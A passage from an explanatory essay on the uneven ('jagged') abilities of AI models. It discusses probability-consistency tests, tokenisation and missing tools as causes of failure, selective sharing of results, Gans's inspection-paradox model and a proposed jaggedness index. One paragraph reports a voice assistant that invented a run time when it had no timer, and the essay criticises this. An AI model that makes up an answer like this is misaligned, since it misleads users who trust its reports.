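Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation, so a model could not adjust one to fit another. The direct answer differed from the calculated one by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Haiku 5.5 made larger errors on some questions, and these errors persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

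All seven models were, on average, nearly consistent on artificial problems that stated every probability and needed only a calculation. When problems used words such as "usually" instead of numbers, Gemini 3.8 Flash was still nearly consistent at diagnosing a fault from an inspection log, but it did much worse on claims that chained several facts together. Its average gap on those claims was equivalent to about 16 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exactly consistent on most questions but persistently inconsistent on a few, including some that stated every probability. Longer reasoning was not associated with better consistency.

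This is a recent example of performance differing sharply between similar tasks, but it does not test the pattern-matching claim, because Potash did not measure how familiar the questions were. The study also had no human participants for comparison, and people's probability judgements are known to be inconsistent. Nobody appears to have published the most relevant kind of test for the newest models, in which people and models answer matched familiar and unfamiliar questions.

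### Input and tools

Some failures that look like poor reasoning may begin earlier, when the model processes the question. Poor vision could explain much of the clock result. Tokenisation groups letters into larger units, which makes it harder to count the letters in a word or read scrambled text. This probably contributed to the open-weight models' losses on scrambled competition problems.

But tokenisation can't easily explain why GPT-4 decoded a shift of 3 far better than a shift of 2, since it hides the letters in both. It is even less relevant to the altered riddles and the car-wash question, which consist of ordinary words. Input wasn't the main obstacle in ARC-AGI-3 either, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not have scored 97.1% on the known game if it had been unable to read the screen.

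Missing tools explain other failures. In a clip that R&D World describes, a TikTok user asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time a mile run, stopped it seconds later and got the answer "10 minutes and 12 seconds". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the voice model had no tool for starting a timer. The missing tool explains why the model couldn't time the run, but not why it gave a made-up time, because a model doesn't need a clock to answer that it has none.

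The gap between the two harnesses shows that a lack of memory between moves also explains much of the low scoring on ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't explain the rise from 7.8% to 62.7% within the Standard harness, where newer models succeeded without the extra memory. Tools are also irrelevant to the question of whether to drive to a car wash, which requires no lookup or calculation. The models usually answered correctly when the question stated the condition.

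### Weaker models and selected examples

People often compare the best results of a company's top model with the mistakes of its free one. The timer clip came from a voice mode, while records in mathematics come from models that may reason for hours. In Wunderlich's car-wash test, most models never chose to drive, but Claude Opus 4.6 did so every time. Potash similarly found that small, fast models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

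This explanation works less well when a capable model fails one kind of question but passes a similar kind. On CORE-100, GPT-5.4 got about half of its answers wrong when an object had to be present but made no errors on the other kinds of condition. The riddle study ran its models without extended thinking, so the strongest ones may do better on altered riddles when they reason first.

Selective sharing makes failures seem more common than they are. If a service answers 100 million questions a day and one answer in 100,000 is absurd, it still produces 1,000 absurd answers a day, enough for people to keep sharing new ones on social media. A screenshot shows that a failure can happen, but not how often. Benchmarks built from questions that a strong model had failed, such as Wu, Xue and colleagues' impossible requests, have the same selection bias.

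Companies also share results selectively. Their launch announcements list the open problems a model solved, but rarely how many it attempted. Measuring how often a model succeeds requires choosing questions without looking at its answers, then counting every result. Selective sharing can't explain why results differ between versions of the same riddle, because Fascendini and colleagues counted the models' answers to every version.

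Human ability is also uneven. A good chess player, for example, may be bad at mental arithmetic. Human unevenness weakens any argument that treats unevenness alone as proof of pattern matching, but it does not explain why removing the trick from a riddle makes it easier for people and harder for models, or why models beat experts on science questions but do less than half as well as experts on PaperArena.

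None of these explanations rules out pattern matching, and several may apply to the same failure. The evidence least affected by them comes from text questions that need no tools and have scores for both humans and strong models. CORE-100 meets these conditions, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all of its presence questions correctly. The evidence of pattern matching is therefore considerably weaker for the strongest models than for the rest.

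### Why a good average can hide local errors

Users care less about an AI's average accuracy than about whether its next answer will be right. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses a simple economic model to explain how the first can be a poor guide to the second. In this model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answer only at certain points. Between those points it has to estimate, so its answers there are less reliable.

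Suppose the spans of the bridge alternate between 2 and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span they experience is

0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

This is called the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would trust the bridge based on the first figure but should reject it based on the second. If the pylons stand at random points, the effect is larger, and the average span a walker experiences is twice the ordinary average.

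In Gans's model, the expected squared error at any point is

(distance to the pylon behind × distance to the pylon ahead) / length of the span

In the middle of a 2-metre span this is 1 × 1 / 2 = 0.5, and in the middle of an 8-metre span it is 4 × 4 / 8 = 2. The error is four times as large in the longer span, but the user can't see the pylons, so a question from either span may look equally safe.

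If the number of pylons is doubled evenly, the spans shorten to 1 and 4 metres. The errors halve, but the walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans concludes that making AI systems bigger reduces overall error without making it more even, so average scores can rise while surprising failures continue.

That conclusion depends on where the new knowledge goes. Doubling the pylons adds two for every 10 metres of bridge and brings the walker's average span down to 3.4 metres. Putting both new pylons in the 8-metre span instead would make the spans almost equal and bring the average down to about 2.5 metres. Gans calls this improving regularity. Developers who look for weak areas and train on them are trying to do the same, although they can only fill the gaps they find.

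Real language models can also be more erratic than Gans's model, in which extra knowledge never makes any answer less reliable. Claude Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 on one of the Witness games, and GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on the car-wash question.

The calculation also assumes that users' questions are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common subjects, where models know the most, they will meet fewer errors than an even spread suggests. A walker who spent 80% of the distance on short spans would experience an average span of only 3.2 metres. In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) states more generally that an organisation does worse than a benchmark suggests exactly when the tasks it uses the system for most are the ones the system handles worst.

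Suppose a model gets 2% of routine letters wrong and 20% of contract reviews. A benchmark with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 11%. A law firm whose work is 90% contract reviews will see 18.2%, and an office whose work is 90% letters will see 3.8%. Gans recommends that companies publish results for each type of task, so buyers can work out the error rate for their own mix of work.

A user who knew where a system was reliable could use it only there, and the system would be useful even if its average performance were poor. Potash's results suggest a way to find this out, at least partly. In every model he tested, answers that disagreed more with the model's own related judgements tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. A user can check for this disagreement without knowing the right answer. Part of the correlation is automatic, since two conflicting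 answers can't both be right, but disagreement is still a useful warning.

### Measuring jaggedness

To find out whether models are becoming less uneven, researchers need a number they can follow over time. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, compare the model with people on each task:

z = (model's score − people's average) / standard deviation of people's scores

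They limit z to a range such as −3 to 3, so that one extreme result can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of a model's z across all the tasks. If a model exceeds people by the same amount on every task, J is 0. The baseline for each task is people's average, so the index accounts for people also finding some tasks harder than others.

The worked example has two tasks, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 on AIME, where people averaged 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, so z = 1.99. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, where people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8, so z = −1.02. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z values, about 1.5. The newer Gemini 3 Pro was both more capable and less jagged by this measure, with z values of 2.29 and 0.47 and a J of 0.91.

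The researchers offer this only to illustrate the method, but it also shows a weakness of the method. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already near the maximum score in mathematics, so the newer model had more room to improve in visual reasoning, which lowers J. Even a model with perfect scores on both tests would count as jagged, with z values of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47, because people's scores vary by different amounts on the two tests.

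The choice of tasks matters even more. Broad categories such as mathematics and visual reasoning can't reveal that a model recommends driving to one errand and walking to another when both need the car. To measure that kind of unevenness, researchers would have to apply the index to closely matched questions, with human scores for each. They would also need to keep some questions private, or J could fall because developers had trained their models on them.

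Some of the largest gaps are closing quickly on benchmarks that researchers have repeated, including ARC-AGI-3 and RoboDojo, a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot. Hindustan Times reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 64.9%. Anthropic says the improvement extends to robot tasks it never explicitly trained the model on, but outsiders can't check this without a list of the training tasks.

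There is less evidence on whether the unevenness is shrinking overall or moving to tasks that attract less attention. Claude Opus 5 gained less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, which suggests that some of the unevenness is moving, at least for that model. Ethan Mollick, who helped introduce the word "jagged", still uses it for the newest models. thezvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" in November 2026.
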